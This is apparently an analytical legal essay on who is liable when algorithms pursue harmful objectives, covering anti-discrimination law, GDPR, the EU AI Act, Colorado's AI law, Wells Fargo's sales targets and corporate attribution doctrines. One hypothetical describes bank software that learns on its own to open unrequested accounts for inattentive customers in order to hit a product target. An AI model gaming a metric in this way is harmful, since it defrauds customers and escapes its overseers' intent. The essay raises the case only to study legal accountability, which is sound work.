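In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using disparate-impact liability "to the maximum degree possible" (quoted by the Justice Department in the Federal Register, 2025). That September the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, told its investigators to close all pending charges based on disparate impact, according to Dorsey (2025). Cooley's *DOJ Ends Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VI, Narrowing Civil Rights Enforcement* reports that the main banking regulator removed the doctrine from its supervisory guidance.

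The Justice Department went further on 9 June 2026, in a formal opinion that called the EEOC's approach unconstitutional to the extent that it allows liability for effects without regard to an employer's likely intent. HR Law Watch's *Disparate Impact Theory Faces Further Federal Scrutiny* (2026) adds that the departments of Transportation and Labor soon dropped disparate impact from their rules under Title VI, which bars race discrimination in federally funded programmes. The Department of Health and Human Services followed in July, though it will still consider statistical disparities, but only as evidence of intentional discrimination. That is little use against a mistaken proxy like Impact Pro's, because nobody seems to have intended the disparity.

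The government's main argument is that fear of liability pushes employers to take race into account to avoid statistical disparities. *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009) gives this some support. New Haven had thrown out a firefighters' promotion exam because nearly all the successful candidates were White, and the Supreme Court held that the city had discriminated against them. The argument is weaker against a hospital that decides, before scoring anyone, to rank patients by illness instead of cost, because that decision takes nothing away from a particular patient and applies the same rule to everyone. A court might still object if racial balance were the hospital's only reason.

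Private claims survive in part, because Title VII still contains the three steps and workers can sue under it. The courts will decide whether the Justice Department is right about the Constitution. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a man who said that more than 100 employers had rejected him through Workday's hiring software sued Workday instead of the employers. A federal judge in California allowed this in 2024, on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent.

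The Supreme Court ruled in 2001 that individuals cannot sue under Title VI over discriminatory effects alone. Only agencies could pursue those cases, and now that they have stopped, people with such complaints are "effectively without recourse" under Title VI, according to LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations* (2026). The Fair Housing Act and some state laws still recognise disparate impact, and New York's regulators did not need federal permission to challenge Impact Pro.

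### The rule on patient care tools

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bans discrimination by race, sex, age, disability and some other traits in federally funded health care. A 2024 rule applies the ban to *patient care decision support tools*, meaning anything from a paper flowchart to an AI system that supports clinical decisions. According to AGORA's *Nondiscrimination in the use of patient care decision support tools*, hospitals and insurers also have an "ongoing duty" to make reasonable efforts to identify tools whose inputs measure one of those traits. They must then make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of discrimination from using those tools. Both duties have applied since May 2025.

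The duty to identify a tool depends on its inputs, not its target. Impact Pro excluded race from its inputs but included age and sex, so a hospital would have had to list it for a reason unrelated to its flaw. If the developer had also removed age and sex, the duty would have disappeared, but the model would still have ranked patients by cost. HHS knew of the problem when it wrote the rule, since its explanation cites the Impact Pro study. It decided that hospitals need not track down every tool whose inputs indirectly measure race or disability, because there are too many possibilities.

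The general ban on discrimination still covers such tools. If a hospital knows or should know that a tool could discriminate, HHS also expects it to check public sources or ask the developer about the tool. A hospital that keeps using a tool with a cost proxy could therefore break the rule, although the rule does not require hospitals to find out what their tools predict.

In deciding what is reasonable, HHS will consider, among other things, the organisation's size, whether it has a process for evaluating its tools, whether it customised the tool, and whether the developer warned it. *The future of algorithmic nondiscrimination compliance* (La Cava, 2025) uses a simulation to illustrate how hard the rule is to interpret, and proposes a standard guide for health systems.

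HHS rejected proposals from people who commented on the draft to make hospitals share liability with developers, to hold developers liable without proof of fault, and to exempt hospitals that use a tool as its maker intended. Each organisation the law covers is responsible for its own use of a tool, and the law covers developers only if they receive federal health funding, directly or indirectly. Hospitals decide what a high score entitles a patient to, which is a good reason to bind them. But HHS accepted that developers might not ordinarily tell hospitals how they trained a tool. A separate federal rule requires makers of certified health-record software to disclose some of this information.

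At a professional association's request, HHS agreed to consider, case by case, whether employers pressure clinicians to follow an algorithm against their own judgement. This is the closest it came to addressing the targets that managers set. A requirement that every rehabilitation stay end within 1% of the forecast would be an obvious candidate for this consideration, and HHS's rule covers tools that judge whether care is medically necessary. The rule does not cover tools for billing, fraud detection or scheduling unless they affect clinical decisions.

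McDermott Will & Emery's *Section 1557 Patient Care Decision Support Tools*, written before the duties took effect, predicted that the Trump administration would probably revise or repeal the Section 1557 regulations. A court has since struck down parts of them on gender identity, but the rest remain in force, including the provisions on decision support tools, according to a notice in the Federal Register (2026).

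It is less certain how much the ban helps someone who can prove only an unequal effect. HHS's July 2026 change applied only to Title VI, but the Section 1557 regulations borrow some prohibitions from the Title VI regulations, which may weaken race claims. Disability claims rest on a different statute. CHLPI (2025), a health-law centre at Harvard, gives the example of people with HIV who challenged an insurance plan for making them get their medicine by post instead of from a local pharmacy. An appeals court let their claim proceed in 2020.

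### A right to a human and an explanation

Article 22 of the GDPR, which the Dutch regulator applied when it fined Uber, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation may make such a decision if a contract requires it, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. Unless a law provides other safeguards, the person can then give their side, contest the result and ask for a human to intervene.

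Companies could once get around this easily by having one firm calculate a score and another act on it. A German bank refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, the country's main credit agency, gave her a poor score. SCHUFA would not explain the calculation in detail and said the bank had made the decision. In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the agency could avoid responsibility because it had decided nothing, and the bank could not explain a score it had not calculated. Optum and the hospitals split their knowledge in much the same way.

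Under the ruling, a manager's target can also serve as evidence. If employees must follow a forecast to meet their target, the company can't easily claim that the forecast was only advice.

In February 2025 the court ruled on what an explanation must contain. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract of about €10 a month because of an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. A mathematical formula would not be enough, but an explanation of how different data would have changed the result might be. If the company claims a trade secret, it must give the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the customer can see.

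A lender could give a correct explanation of this kind without revealing its objective. Suppose a lender's software accepts applicants whose loans will bring an expected profit of at least €50. Each loan costs €60 to administer, and interest is 8% a year. Anna wants €1,000 for one year and is certain to repay, so the lender would make

80 − 60 = €20,

and the software refuses her. Ben wants €1,000 for three years and would pay €240 in interest, but there is a 10% chance that he will pay nothing at all. His expected profit is

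0.9 × 240 − 0.1 × 1,000 − 60 = €56,

so he gets the loan. Anna asks for a human review. The reviewer, who has to apply the same €50 threshold, checks the figures and refuses her again. The lender explains that she would have succeeded if she had asked for three years. Anna now knows how to get the loan, but she may still believe that the lender doubted she would repay it.

Like Uber's low-rated drivers, Anna needed a reviewer with the authority to overrule the system. In her case, the reviewer had to be able to decide that reliable borrowers should not lose out to risky ones for wanting to repay sooner. Article 22 does not clearly require companies to give reviewers that much authority.

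Other parts of the GDPR require organisations to state the purpose for which they use personal data. Where the risks are high, they must also assess whether the processing is necessary and proportionate to that purpose. But a lender could state its purpose as "assessing loan applications" whether its model predicts repayment or profit. A regulator could press for more detail in the assessment, though the law does not expressly require organisations to state what a model is designed to maximise.

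### The AI Act asks what a system optimises for

The EU's AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk AI system (usually its developer) to prepare technical documentation before selling it. This must include "what the system is designed to optimise for" and the reasons for the main design choices. The provider must also examine its assumptions about what its data are supposed to measure. For a model like Impact Pro, an honest developer would have had to write that the model predicts total spending and assumes that spending reflects need, and might have noticed the problem while doing so.

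The provider must also identify foreseeable risks to people's health, safety and fundamental rights, and reduce them to an acceptable level. The Act therefore partly makes the provider justify its objective, but it does not forbid a self-serving one, and what counts as acceptable is open to argument. The people the system scores cannot demand the provider's documentation, as regulators can, but they can ask the deployer to explain the system's role in certain decisions about them.

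Deployers must assign competent people to oversee the system. Public bodies, lenders and some insurers must assess its effects on fundamental rights before they first use it. A deployer can become the provider by changing what a system is for. A public hospital that used a model sold for budgeting to decide who was eligible for care could take on the provider's duties. Those duties would then apply to some hospitals that the product liability rules don't cover.

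The Act can still fail to reach two kinds of harmful objective. The file describes what the software optimises, so it need not mention a target that the deployer's managers later set for their staff. The Act's definition of AI also leaves out systems that only carry out rules written by people, so it would exclude Robodebt's averaging.

None of the high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment that took effect in July postponed them. Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI that is part of another product. Stand-alone systems include those used in employment, education and credit assessment, according to the National Law Review (2026), while AI in medical devices has the later date.

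However, the amendment may make testing easier. It widens the legal basis on which companies can use personal data to detect bias, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains. Testing a proxy can require such data. The researchers who examined Impact Pro, for example, could find the gap only because they knew each patient's race.

### Colorado's retreat to disclosure

Colorado passed the first broad American law on high-risk AI in 2024. It would have required developers and deployers to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination, and deployers to write impact assessments stating a system's purpose and intended uses. The law never took effect. A federal court blocked its enforcement in April 2026 (Scace, 2026, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*), and the state replaced it in May.

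DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) notes that the new law, SB 26-189, drops the duty to prevent discrimination. The law applies when automated technology "materially influences" an important decision about someone, such as one about a job or a place in education. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado Rewrites Its Landmark AI Law* (2026) describes a shift from impact assessments towards telling people about the technology, explaining unfavourable outcomes, correcting wrong data and providing meaningful human review. The law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, though Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warns that a lawsuit by the AI company xAI could delay it.

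The new law may cover a broader range of technology than the EU's. It applies to technology that processes personal data and "uses computation to generate output", according to Baker Botts' *Colorado Repeals and Replaces AI Act*, which seems to include a fixed formula like Robodebt's. But its remedies suit a person whose data are wrong, and the casual worker in the Robodebt example would have had nothing to correct. An explanation would at least have told her that the software had averaged her wages, and a reviewer could have cancelled the debt, unless the reviewer had to apply the same rule.

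Colorado's old law would have required deployers to state their software's purpose in an impact assessment, though not necessarily the exact quantity it maximised. The new law does not appear to require anyone to justify an objective, but the state's ordinary discrimination laws still apply.

| Law | What triggers it | Whom it binds | Does it examine the objective? | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
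| Disparate impact under Title VII | A practice with an unequal effect on a protected group | Employers, and possibly software firms acting as their agents | Yes, if the claimant challenges the target | Court orders and back pay |
| Section 1557 tools rule | Use of a tool in clinical decisions; protected traits among its inputs trigger the duty to check it | Federally funded health-care organisations | Only if it leads to discrimination | Federal investigation or a private suit |
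| GDPR, Article 22 | A significant decision based solely on automated processing | Whoever decides, including the maker of a decisive score | No | Human review, explanation, fines and compensation |
| EU AI Act (from December 2027) | A high-risk use of AI | Providers and, to a lesser extent, deployers | Yes, the provider must record it and manage its risks | Fines, orders to fix or withdraw the system, and explanation |
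| Colorado SB 26-189 (from January 2027) | Automated technology that materially influences an important decision | Developers and deployers | No | Explanation, correction and human review |

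## When are managers and directors liable for the targets they set?

Most laws on discrimination, data and AI bind organisations, so a manager who chose a harmful target rarely pays anything personally. Holding the manager liable requires a law that covers individuals and evidence of what the manager knew. In a case that did not involve AI, regulators spent almost ten years trying to hold managers liable at Wells Fargo, a large American bank where sales targets led staff to cheat customers.

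### Wells Fargo's sales targets

Wells Fargo judged its retail business by *cross-selling*, the number of products (such as accounts, cards and loans) that each household held. This was a plausible proxy for good service, since people who like their bank tend to use more of its products. The average household had about six, and managers wanted eight.

Suppose a branch serves 1,000 households with six products each. To reach a target of eight per household, staff have to add 2,000 products. If customers want only 500, staff must either miss the target or add 1,500 products that nobody asked for. The accuracy test then indicates that the target is at fault, because meeting it perfectly would still hurt customers.

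Some Wells Fargo branch employees, who could lose their jobs for selling too little, opened accounts in customers' names without telling them. ThinkAdvisor's *Ex-Wells Fargo Executives Face Millions in Fines for Misconduct* (2025) reports that the abuses also included moving customers' money without consent and falsely claiming that some products came only as a package. The bank paid $190 million in penalties in September 2016 and $3 billion in 2020 to settle federal investigations.

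The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, brought cases against eleven Wells Fargo executives. American Banker's *OCC settles its last remaining Wells Fargo case for $0* describes how those cases ended.

| Who | Outcome |
|---|---|
| About 5,300 employees | Wells Fargo fired them over five years |
| John Stumpf, chief executive | Resigned, paid $17.5 million and accepted a ban from banking |
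| Carrie Tolstedt, head of retail banking | Pleaded guilty to obstructing a bank examination; sentence included home confinement; banned from banking |
| James Strother, general counsel | Paid $3.5 million |
| Michael Loughlin, chief risk officer | Paid $1.25 million |
| David Julian, chief auditor | Paid $100,000 after the OCC had ordered $7 million |
| Paul McLinko, audit director | Paid $50,000 after the OCC had ordered $1.5 million |
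| Claudia Russ Anderson, risk officer for retail banking | Paid nothing after the OCC had ordered $10 million and a ban |

Tolstedt was the only executive to face criminal charges, and her crime was obstructing the regulator's examination, not setting or enforcing the targets. As with Robodebt, the most serious findings against individuals concerned deception.

The case against Russ Anderson concerned the sales targets more directly. Among other things, the OCC (2025) found that she had "failed to credibly challenge the bank's incentive compensation program" between 2013 and 2016. It also accused her of telling examiners that "no one loses their job because they did not meet sales goals". She denied the allegations and appealed, and the OCC settled for nothing shortly before the hearing. Her lawyers said the case had never had merit, while the OCC said all its actions had been warranted.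 The retired judge who had heard the case guessed that the agency expected to lose in the appeals court.

Russ Anderson argues that 5,300 dismissals were not many for a bank with 6,000 branches. That is about one a year for every six branches. But the figure includes only the people the bank caught, and American Banker reports that executives took steps that reduced the number of employees flagged for misconduct.

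It is much easier to prove that an employee opened a false account than that an executive is responsible for it. The employee's name is on the paperwork, while the executive can say that the bank forbade cheating and fired people for it. Executives can also afford to fight longer. The bank's insurance paid to defend Russ Anderson and the two auditors, which may have cost more than $100 million. The OCC collected a little over $43 million in penalties from all the executives combined.

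### Whose mind counts as the company's?

Many serious offences require proof that the defendant knew or intended something. A company has no mind of its own, so courts have to decide whose knowledge and intentions count as the company's.

Under *vicarious liability*, a company is liable for wrongs its employees commit in the course of their work. American courts apply this to crimes as well as civil claims, usually if the employee meant to benefit the company. English courts apply it to civil claims and to some offences that need no proof of fault. Horder (2025), in *Corporate Criminal Liability Under the Crime and Policing Bill 2025*, gives the example of a grocery company convicted in 1902 because a worker in its Richmond shop sold a customer substandard butter.

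For crimes that do require fault, English judges traditionally held a company at fault only if the people who directed it, in effect its directors, were at fault. In *Tesco v Nattrass* (1971), a Tesco shop ran out of washing powder at the advertised price and charged a customer more. The shop's manager should have noticed, but the judges treated him as a separate person from Tesco, which escaped conviction because it had taken reasonable care. Solicitors Journal's *Corporate crime and the senior manager test* quotes one of the judges, Lord Morris: "We do not punish people in criminal courts for the misdeeds of others." The rule favours large companies, whose directors are far removed from daily operations.

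Parliament relaxed the rule for attributing crimes to companies in 2023 for economic crimes such as fraud, and then for every offence from 29 June 2026, as CMS's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* explains. A company now commits an offence if a senior manager commits it while acting within the actual or apparent scope of their authority. Whether someone is a senior manager depends on what they do, not their title, and Withers' *Crime and Policing Act 2026* says the term is likely to include anyone with a significant role in deciding how a substantial part of the business is run. Having good compliance procedures is not a defence for the company, according to Osborne Clarke's *UK Crime and Policing Act 2026 widens corporate criminal liability* (2026).

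A head of sales could easily be a senior manager, but the rule applies only if that person commits an offence, and setting an ambitious target isn't one. Prosecutors would have to prove more, for example that the manager intended staff to commit fraud. Horder objects that the rule is also too broad, because a company could be guilty of speeding if a senior manager drove too fast to close a deal. It is hard to say how prosecutors will use the rule. As of February 2026, nobody had used the 2023 version in a publicised case, according to Clifford Chance's *Major changes to corporate criminal liability in the UK* (2026).

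Suppose a bank replaces its branch staff with software instructed to raise the number of products per household. The software learns that some customers never read their statements, and opens accounts for them. These customers pay the same fees as Wells Fargo's did, but no employee has committed fraud, so there is no employee's crime to attribute to the bank. The directors don't know that any particular account is false, and no senior manager has committed an offence. The customers could still sue to get their fees back, since that doesn't usually require proof of intent, but a prosecutor who has to prove dishonesty may be unable to show that anyone was dishonest.

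### Counting the algorithm's conduct as the company's

The law professor Mihailis Diamantis thinks this gap gives companies a reason to automate hastily, as a way of managing legal risk. Diamantis (2021), in *Algorithms Acting Badly*, proposes treating what an algorithm does as the company's own act if the company meets two conditions:

- *Control:* it has substantial power to prevent the injury. Relevant powers include designing the algorithm, modifying it, overriding its decisions and switching it off. A company can also have them indirectly, through its legal or economic influence over another firm.
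- *Benefit:* it claims substantial productive benefits from the algorithm.

An algorithm's act counts as a business's own only if the business both controls the algorithm and benefits from the act. A business that relies on a search engine benefits from it but can't control it, so the search engine's wrongs are not the business's acts. A social network controls its platform, but if a user sends threats through it and the network gains nothing from them, the threats are not the network's acts. The bank in the example meets both conditions, so opening the false accounts was its own act.

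More than one company can meet the test. Impact Pro's developer could redesign the model, a hospital could override the scores or stop using them, and both expected to gain from the model.

Diamantis admits the test would be expensive to apply, because lawyers would have to gather evidence about who held which powers and who profited. "Substantial" is also vague, but he prefers that to a fixed threshold, which companies could avoid by dividing control among several firms. He also rejects making companies pay for every injury their algorithms cause, because he thinks that would discourage useful software.

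A bigger limitation for harmful objectives is that the test covers only acts. Where the law requires fault, someone would still have to prove that the company was at fault, which is usually harder than proving that it acted. For example, when a hospital's software ranks patients, few people would deny that the hospital ranked them, but they would disagree about what the hospital knew and wanted.

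### Reading intent from a system

To fill that gap, the Australian law professor Elise Bant argues in *Catching the Corporate Conscience* that a company's state of mind shows in its systems, policies and practices, an idea she calls *systems intentionality*. For the automated bank, a court would look at what managers told the software to maximise, whether it had to obtain a customer's consent, and what happened when customers complained. The court would not need to find an employee who meant to deceive anybody.

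Judges of the High Court of Australia used this approach in *Productivity Partners Pty Ltd v Australian Competition and Consumer Commission* (2024). Productivity Partners ran Captain Cook College, which sold online diplomas costing up to A$20,000. The government paid the fees and recorded them, plus 20%, as a debt for the student to repay once they earned enough. Students owed nothing if they withdrew within two weeks of starting a unit. The college relied on outside agents to recruit students, and paid them 20% of the fee once a student had stayed enrolled past the two-week deadline.

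The college knew that some agents misled people or signed up students who couldn't do the course, and it had two safeguards. An employee phoned each applicant, usually two days later when the agent had gone, to check that they understood the debt and could cope with the work. The college also withdrew students who didn't take part online and couldn't be reached. By May 2015, about half of new students were leaving before the deadline, many of them withdrawn by the college in this way.

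Agents complained that enrolment was too difficult, and they took recruits elsewhere. On 7 September 2015, with revenue falling, the college let agents sit in on the call and stopped withdrawing students it couldn't reach.

| | November 2014 to 6 September 2015 | 7 September to 18 December 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Enrolments | 1,316 | 7,324 |
| Enrolments that passed the first deadline | 806 | 6,032 |
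| Share of those that never logged in | 27.9% | 86.5% |
| Share of those that did not complete the course | 93.2% | 99.7% |
| Fees the college claimed and kept | A$7.4 million | A$54.2 million |

In the second period, about 5,200 enrolments led to a debt for a course the student never opened, compared with about 225 in the first.

Australian consumer law forbids "unconscionable" conduct, meaning behaviour so far outside accepted commercial standards that it offends conscience. The college argued that it had not intended any misconduct, and that an imperfect system isn't unconscionable. Every judge who addressed this argument rejected it. Justice Michelle Gordon, who drew on Bant's work, held that the college had sought higher profits by removing safeguards it knew to be effective, and that a court could infer its intention from that design. According to Cheong's *Corporate Systems Liability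 and English Attribution Doctrine*, two other judges supported her reasoning.

Justice James Edelman took a related approach in separate reasons. He accepted that the college did not want misled or unsuitable students for their own sake, but held that it had chosen them as its means of making money. The second safeguard shows this most clearly because it removed only people the college couldn't reach, so abolishing it could raise revenue only by charging those people.

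The case didn't involve AI, but its reasoning could apply to AI. Edelman wrote that automated processes can count as a company's own actions if they arise from a system that its senior people authorised. Gordon's list of useful evidence includes pay criteria, how complaints are handled and the default settings of automated programs. The families suing UnitedHealth in the Lokken case obtained an order for similar evidence about staff incentives.

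One danger of this approach is that a careless court, judging in hindsight, could conclude that any hospital using Impact Pro intended to pass over sick Black patients because the software regularly did so. Edelman's reasoning guards against that because, like the doctrine of double effect, it separates harm chosen as a means from harm that is only foreseen, and Impact Pro's harm was not a means to a hospital's savings. Used carefully, then, systems intentionality can distinguish a self-serving objective from a mistaken proxy. But this was easy with Captain Cook College because it removed two safeguards on a known date and for recorded reasons, and few companies leave such clear evidence.

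The idea is also harder to apply to software that learns. Nobody at the automated bank chose to target customers who ignore their statements. A court could reasonably say that the bank adopted the practice by continuing to run the software after the targeting became obvious. But that depends on somebody having noticed it, so the court is again asking what individuals knew.

It is also unclear how far the approach extends. The Australian statute explicitly covers a "system of conduct", which most laws don't. Bant and Faugno (2024), in *Corporate Culture and Systems Intentionality*, considered the idea alongside options for reforming English law, but Parliament adopted the senior-manager rule instead. Cheong argues that English courts in cases about parent companies' duties have begun to reason in a similar way without saying so.

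### What did the manager know?

The law imposes penalties on anyone "knowingly concerned" in a company's breach. A finding that the company intended something neither makes its managers personally liable nor excuses them. The regulator also sued Blake Wills, the chief operating officer of the college's parent company and, for two months, the college's acting chief executive.

Wills had not designed the changes, but he supported them, oversaw their introduction and chaired the August 2015 meeting at which managers came to expect the changes to go ahead. He also knew what the safeguards were for. Months earlier he had discussed an audit of a partner's online campus. That campus had no such withdrawals, and about 85% of its students who passed the deadline had never logged in.

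He argued that he couldn't be liable unless he knew that the college was acting against conscience. The High Court held that he had to know the facts that made the conduct unconscionable, but didn't have to judge it that way himself or know how many students it would hurt. He chose not to give evidence, which made it easier to infer what he knew. In 2025 a court imposed substantial penalties on the college, its parent and a senior executive, according to Sprintlaw's *Australian Competition and Consumer Commission v Productivity Partners Pty Ltd*. By then the college was in administration, a form of insolvency.

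Edelman explained the standard with an example based on an earlier case. An employer sees wire holding a truck's brakes together and sends the driver out anyway, and the truck kills people. The employer is an accessory to dangerous driving if he believed that the brakes put the public at real risk, even if he would not have called the driving "dangerous", but not if he merely noticed the wire and thought nothing of it.

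This standard is harder to meet than negligence. A director who never asked what effects a target would have may be careless, but is not an accessory unless a court finds that the director deliberately avoided the facts. A director who commissioned a study, read about the harm and kept the target would be much easier to hold liable. On its own, this rule would give managers an incentive to stay ignorant.

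### The duty of oversight

Company law partly corrects this by requiring directors to stay informed. The leading cases come from Delaware, the legal home of most large American companies. In *Caremark* (1996), shareholders of a health-care company sued its directors after federal prosecutors charged the company over payments to doctors for referrals. The judge said directors must try in good faith to set up a system that brings such problems to their attention. He also called the claim that directors failed to do this "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" for a claimant to win on.

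In *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), Delaware's supreme court confirmed that directors breach the duty if they:

- completely fail to set up any system for reporting and control; or
- set one up and then consciously fail to oversee it.

Both require bad faith, so even gross carelessness is not enough. Judges dismiss most of these claims before trial, and most of the rest settle. A claim against the directors of Blue Bell, an ice-cream maker, was allowed to proceed in 2019 because the board allegedly had no system for monitoring food safety before contaminated ice cream killed three people. Boeing's directors settled a claim over the safety of the 737 MAX for $237.5 million in 2021. In a 2023 case about McDonald's, a judge held that senior executives owe the same duty within their own areas.

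Approving a metric after warnings could meet this standard, depending on what the warnings said and how the directors responded. Suppose Wells Fargo's board had received reports of forged signatures, along with the branch figures from the earlier example, which showed that customers wanted only 500 of the 2,000 products the target required. Directors who approved the target without asking any questions would face a serious risk of liability. If they kept the target but hired investigators and tightened the checks on new accounts, they would probably not be liable, even if the cheating continued, because an inadequate response is not usually bad faith. The worst evidence would be a record showing that they knew only fraud could meet the target and wanted it met anyway, because Delaware judges treat deliberately running a company by breaking the law as disloyal, however profitable it is.

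Newspaper reports, lawsuits and dismissals had drawn attention to the false accounts at Wells Fargo for years, and in 2017 a federal judge in California, applying Delaware law, let shareholders' claims against the bank's directors and executives proceed. The defendants settled for $240 million, which their insurers paid. The money went to the bank because the shareholders had sued on its behalf. Customers with false accounts had to claim separately.

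Ignoring a warning of harm is much less likely to make directors liable if the harm is legal. In 2009 a Delaware judge dismissed most of a case against Citigroup's directors, who had allegedly ignored signs of trouble in the mortgage market, because the duty of oversight did not make them liable for misjudging a business risk. If a board learns that its pay algorithm leaves drivers waiting longer without pay, it could defend that as a business decision wherever the law permits it. That defence would be weaker for a hospital board told that its software passes over sick Black patients, because the board has been warned of possible illegal discrimination.

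## How should liability be divided among those who set, build and run the system?

A harmful objective often passes through several organisations before it hurts anyone, so a court or legislature has to decide how much each of them pays. A hypothetical case makes it easier to compare scholars' proposals for doing this.

A benefits agency pays 10,000 disabled people £5,000 a year each and reviews 1,000 of their awards annually. Its director orders savings of £2 million from next year's reviews. A vendor trains a model to pick the 1,000 awards whose review will save the most. In the agency's records, most savings came from people who didn't return the review form, so the model picks people who are unlikely to return it, many of whom have a serious mental illness. Caseworkers post the forms. As the agency's rules require, they stop paying anyone who hasn't replied within 30 days. They stop 400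 awards, which saves

400 × £5,000 = £2 million.

Of those 400 people, 100 no longer qualified for the benefit. The other 300 still did, and they lost £1.5 million between them. By the accuracy test, the objective caused their loss, because even a model that predicted savings perfectly would have picked people who don't return forms.

### Tracing the choices

Hilbert (2026), in *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, sorts the human choices behind a machine learning system into five layers. The founding choice is the objective, because the system can't learn until a person has given it one. Other people then pick the training data, put the system to use, give it instructions and monitor the results.

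| Layer | Whom Hilbert names | Who it is in the benefits case |
|---|---|---|
| Objective function | Investor, AI developer | The director, then the vendor |
| Training and alignment | AI developer | The vendor |
| Deployment | Provider, deployer | The agency |
| User interaction | End user | The caseworkers |
| Duty of care after deployment | End user, operator | The agency and the caseworkers |

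At each layer, a court would ask who made the choice, whether it foreseeably caused the harm, and what share of liability that party should bear. A party's share grows the more specifically it intended the result and the better it could foresee the harm. Hilbert compares a developer to the maker of a fair die, who chooses the odds but not any particular roll, and so is responsible for the risks that come with those odds.

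In the benefits case, under Hilbert's table, the vendor would be responsible for an objective that the director set. His principle that responsibility depends on who defined the goal gives a better result. Both defined it here, since the director chose savings and the vendor chose to learn them from records in which a missing form counted as a success. Hilbert makes a similar mistake about Impact Pro when he attributes the bias to the designers' choice of proxy and leaves out the hospitals.

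A bigger problem is that knowing who made a choice doesn't settle whether it was wrong. If the director had run a careful trial and found nothing amiss, her choice would be just as easy to trace. Hilbert deals with this by grading each party on what it knew or should have known, but that is the ordinary test of fault, and it determines how liability is divided more than tracing the choice does.

His other measure, specificity, can misplace blame. A caseworker knows exactly whose payments she is stopping, while the director has never heard of any of the 300. Specificity alone would therefore give the caseworker the largest share, making her a moral crumple zone. Foreseeability would shift blame towards the director, who could easily have found out what happens to people who don't return forms. Hilbert doesn't say how to weigh the two measures when they conflict.

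Victims also care less about how the bill is divided than about whether it is paid in full. Suppose a court assigns 60% of the fault to the director, 30% to the vendor and 10% to the caseworkers. The agency pays for its employees, so it owes £1.05 million and the vendor owes £450,000. If the vendor has gone bankrupt, the 300 victims lose that £450,000 unless the law makes the parties *jointly and severally* liable, which means a victim can collect the whole sum from any of them. Hilbert would keep this rule for harms that nobody can divide cleanly. He also suggests borrowing from American law on polluted sites, which leaves each contributor to prove that its share is small.

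### Comparing software with a careful person

In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, Ayres and Balkin (2024) propose judging AI by objective standards, which compare conduct with what a reasonable person would have done, whatever the defendant was thinking. They argue that laws requiring proof of intent do so largely to protect human freedom, which software doesn't have. For example, a speaker who fears punishment for an honest mistake may stay silent.

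Where a rule requires intent, Ayres and Balkin would presume that an AI program intends the foreseeable results of its actions, and would then ask whether the people who designed, maintained and used it acted reasonably. Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, propose factors for deciding when the law should treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for a particular purpose.

Ayres and Balkin also argue that nobody should get a lower duty of care by replacing a person with software. In the benefits case, if a reasonable agency wouldn't let an employee pick files for review by looking for people too ill to answer their post, the agency can't defend a model that does the same thing. This is a good test because it removes the novelty of the technology from the argument. But if the law lets an agency pursue the same target with human staff, the test would let it use the model too.

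Each party's duty would depend on its role. The vendor would have to test its model, and those tests should have revealed who the model was selecting. Warning the agency wouldn't excuse a careless design. The American health department took a similar approach in its rule on patient care tools, which made each organisation responsible for its own use of a tool.

The proposal seems fairer for compensation than for punishment. A director who never thought about unreturned forms was careless and should perhaps pay compensation, but it would be harsh to convict her under a law written for people who set out to cheat the sick. Ayres and Balkin work out their proposal only for defamation and copyright, so they don't test it on such a case.

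### When nobody can explain the decision

In *Responsibility for Algorithmic Misconduct*, Beckers and Teubner (2023) reject a single rule for all AI. They propose three, depending on how the software and the people around it behave:

- If someone delegates a task to software that makes its own decisions, that person or organisation pays for the software's wrongful decisions, as an employer does for an employee's. One of their examples is a Hong Kong investor who lost more than $20 million in a day through a trading computer. His broker would pay.
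- If people and software work so closely together that nobody can say which of them went wrong, everyone in the network is liable. The producer pays first and then recovers money from the others according to how much each benefited and how much control it had.
- If many programs interact and cause damage together, as trading algorithms did in the "flash crash" of 2010, an industry fund pays.

None of these fits the benefits case well. The rule on delegation applies only if a programmer could not have foreseen or explained the software's wrongful act, and any programmer who looked at the agency's records could have explained this one. The network rule applies only if nobody can attribute the decision to a person or to the software, but here it is clear who did what. The fund is for programs that interact without human involvement. Beckers and Teubner designed their rules to fill gaps in ordinary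 liability, and software that does what people told it to do usually leaves none.

Two of their ideas are still useful. Their rule on delegation would help people who have lost only money, because it covers losses beyond injury and property damage. Dividing the final bill according to benefit and control would put most of it on the agency, which set the target and kept the £2 million, while the vendor earned only a fee.

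### Who could have prevented it most cheaply?

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that the law should charge an accident to whoever could have avoided it most cheaply, even if that party wasn't at fault. Suppose the parties had these options:

- The director could have had officials check 100 stopped awards in a trial, and then changed the target, for £20,000.
- The caseworkers could have visited all 400 people before stopping their payments, at £200 a visit, or £80,000.
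- The vendor could have trained the model to find people who no longer qualified, but only after officials had reassessed thousands of old files, for £200,000.

All of these precautions cost far less than £1.5 million, so a court applying Learned Hand's formula might find every party negligent. Calabresi's approach would place liability on the director's agency, or on the vendor instead if the vendor already knew of the problem and could have sent a warning.

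An economist might count less harm than the recipients do, because the £1.5 million stayed with the government and so wasn't lost to society as a whole. The economist would still count the evictions and hospital stays that followed in full. Where recipients were entitled to the money, its exclusion from the count is a reason not to decide liability by economics alone.

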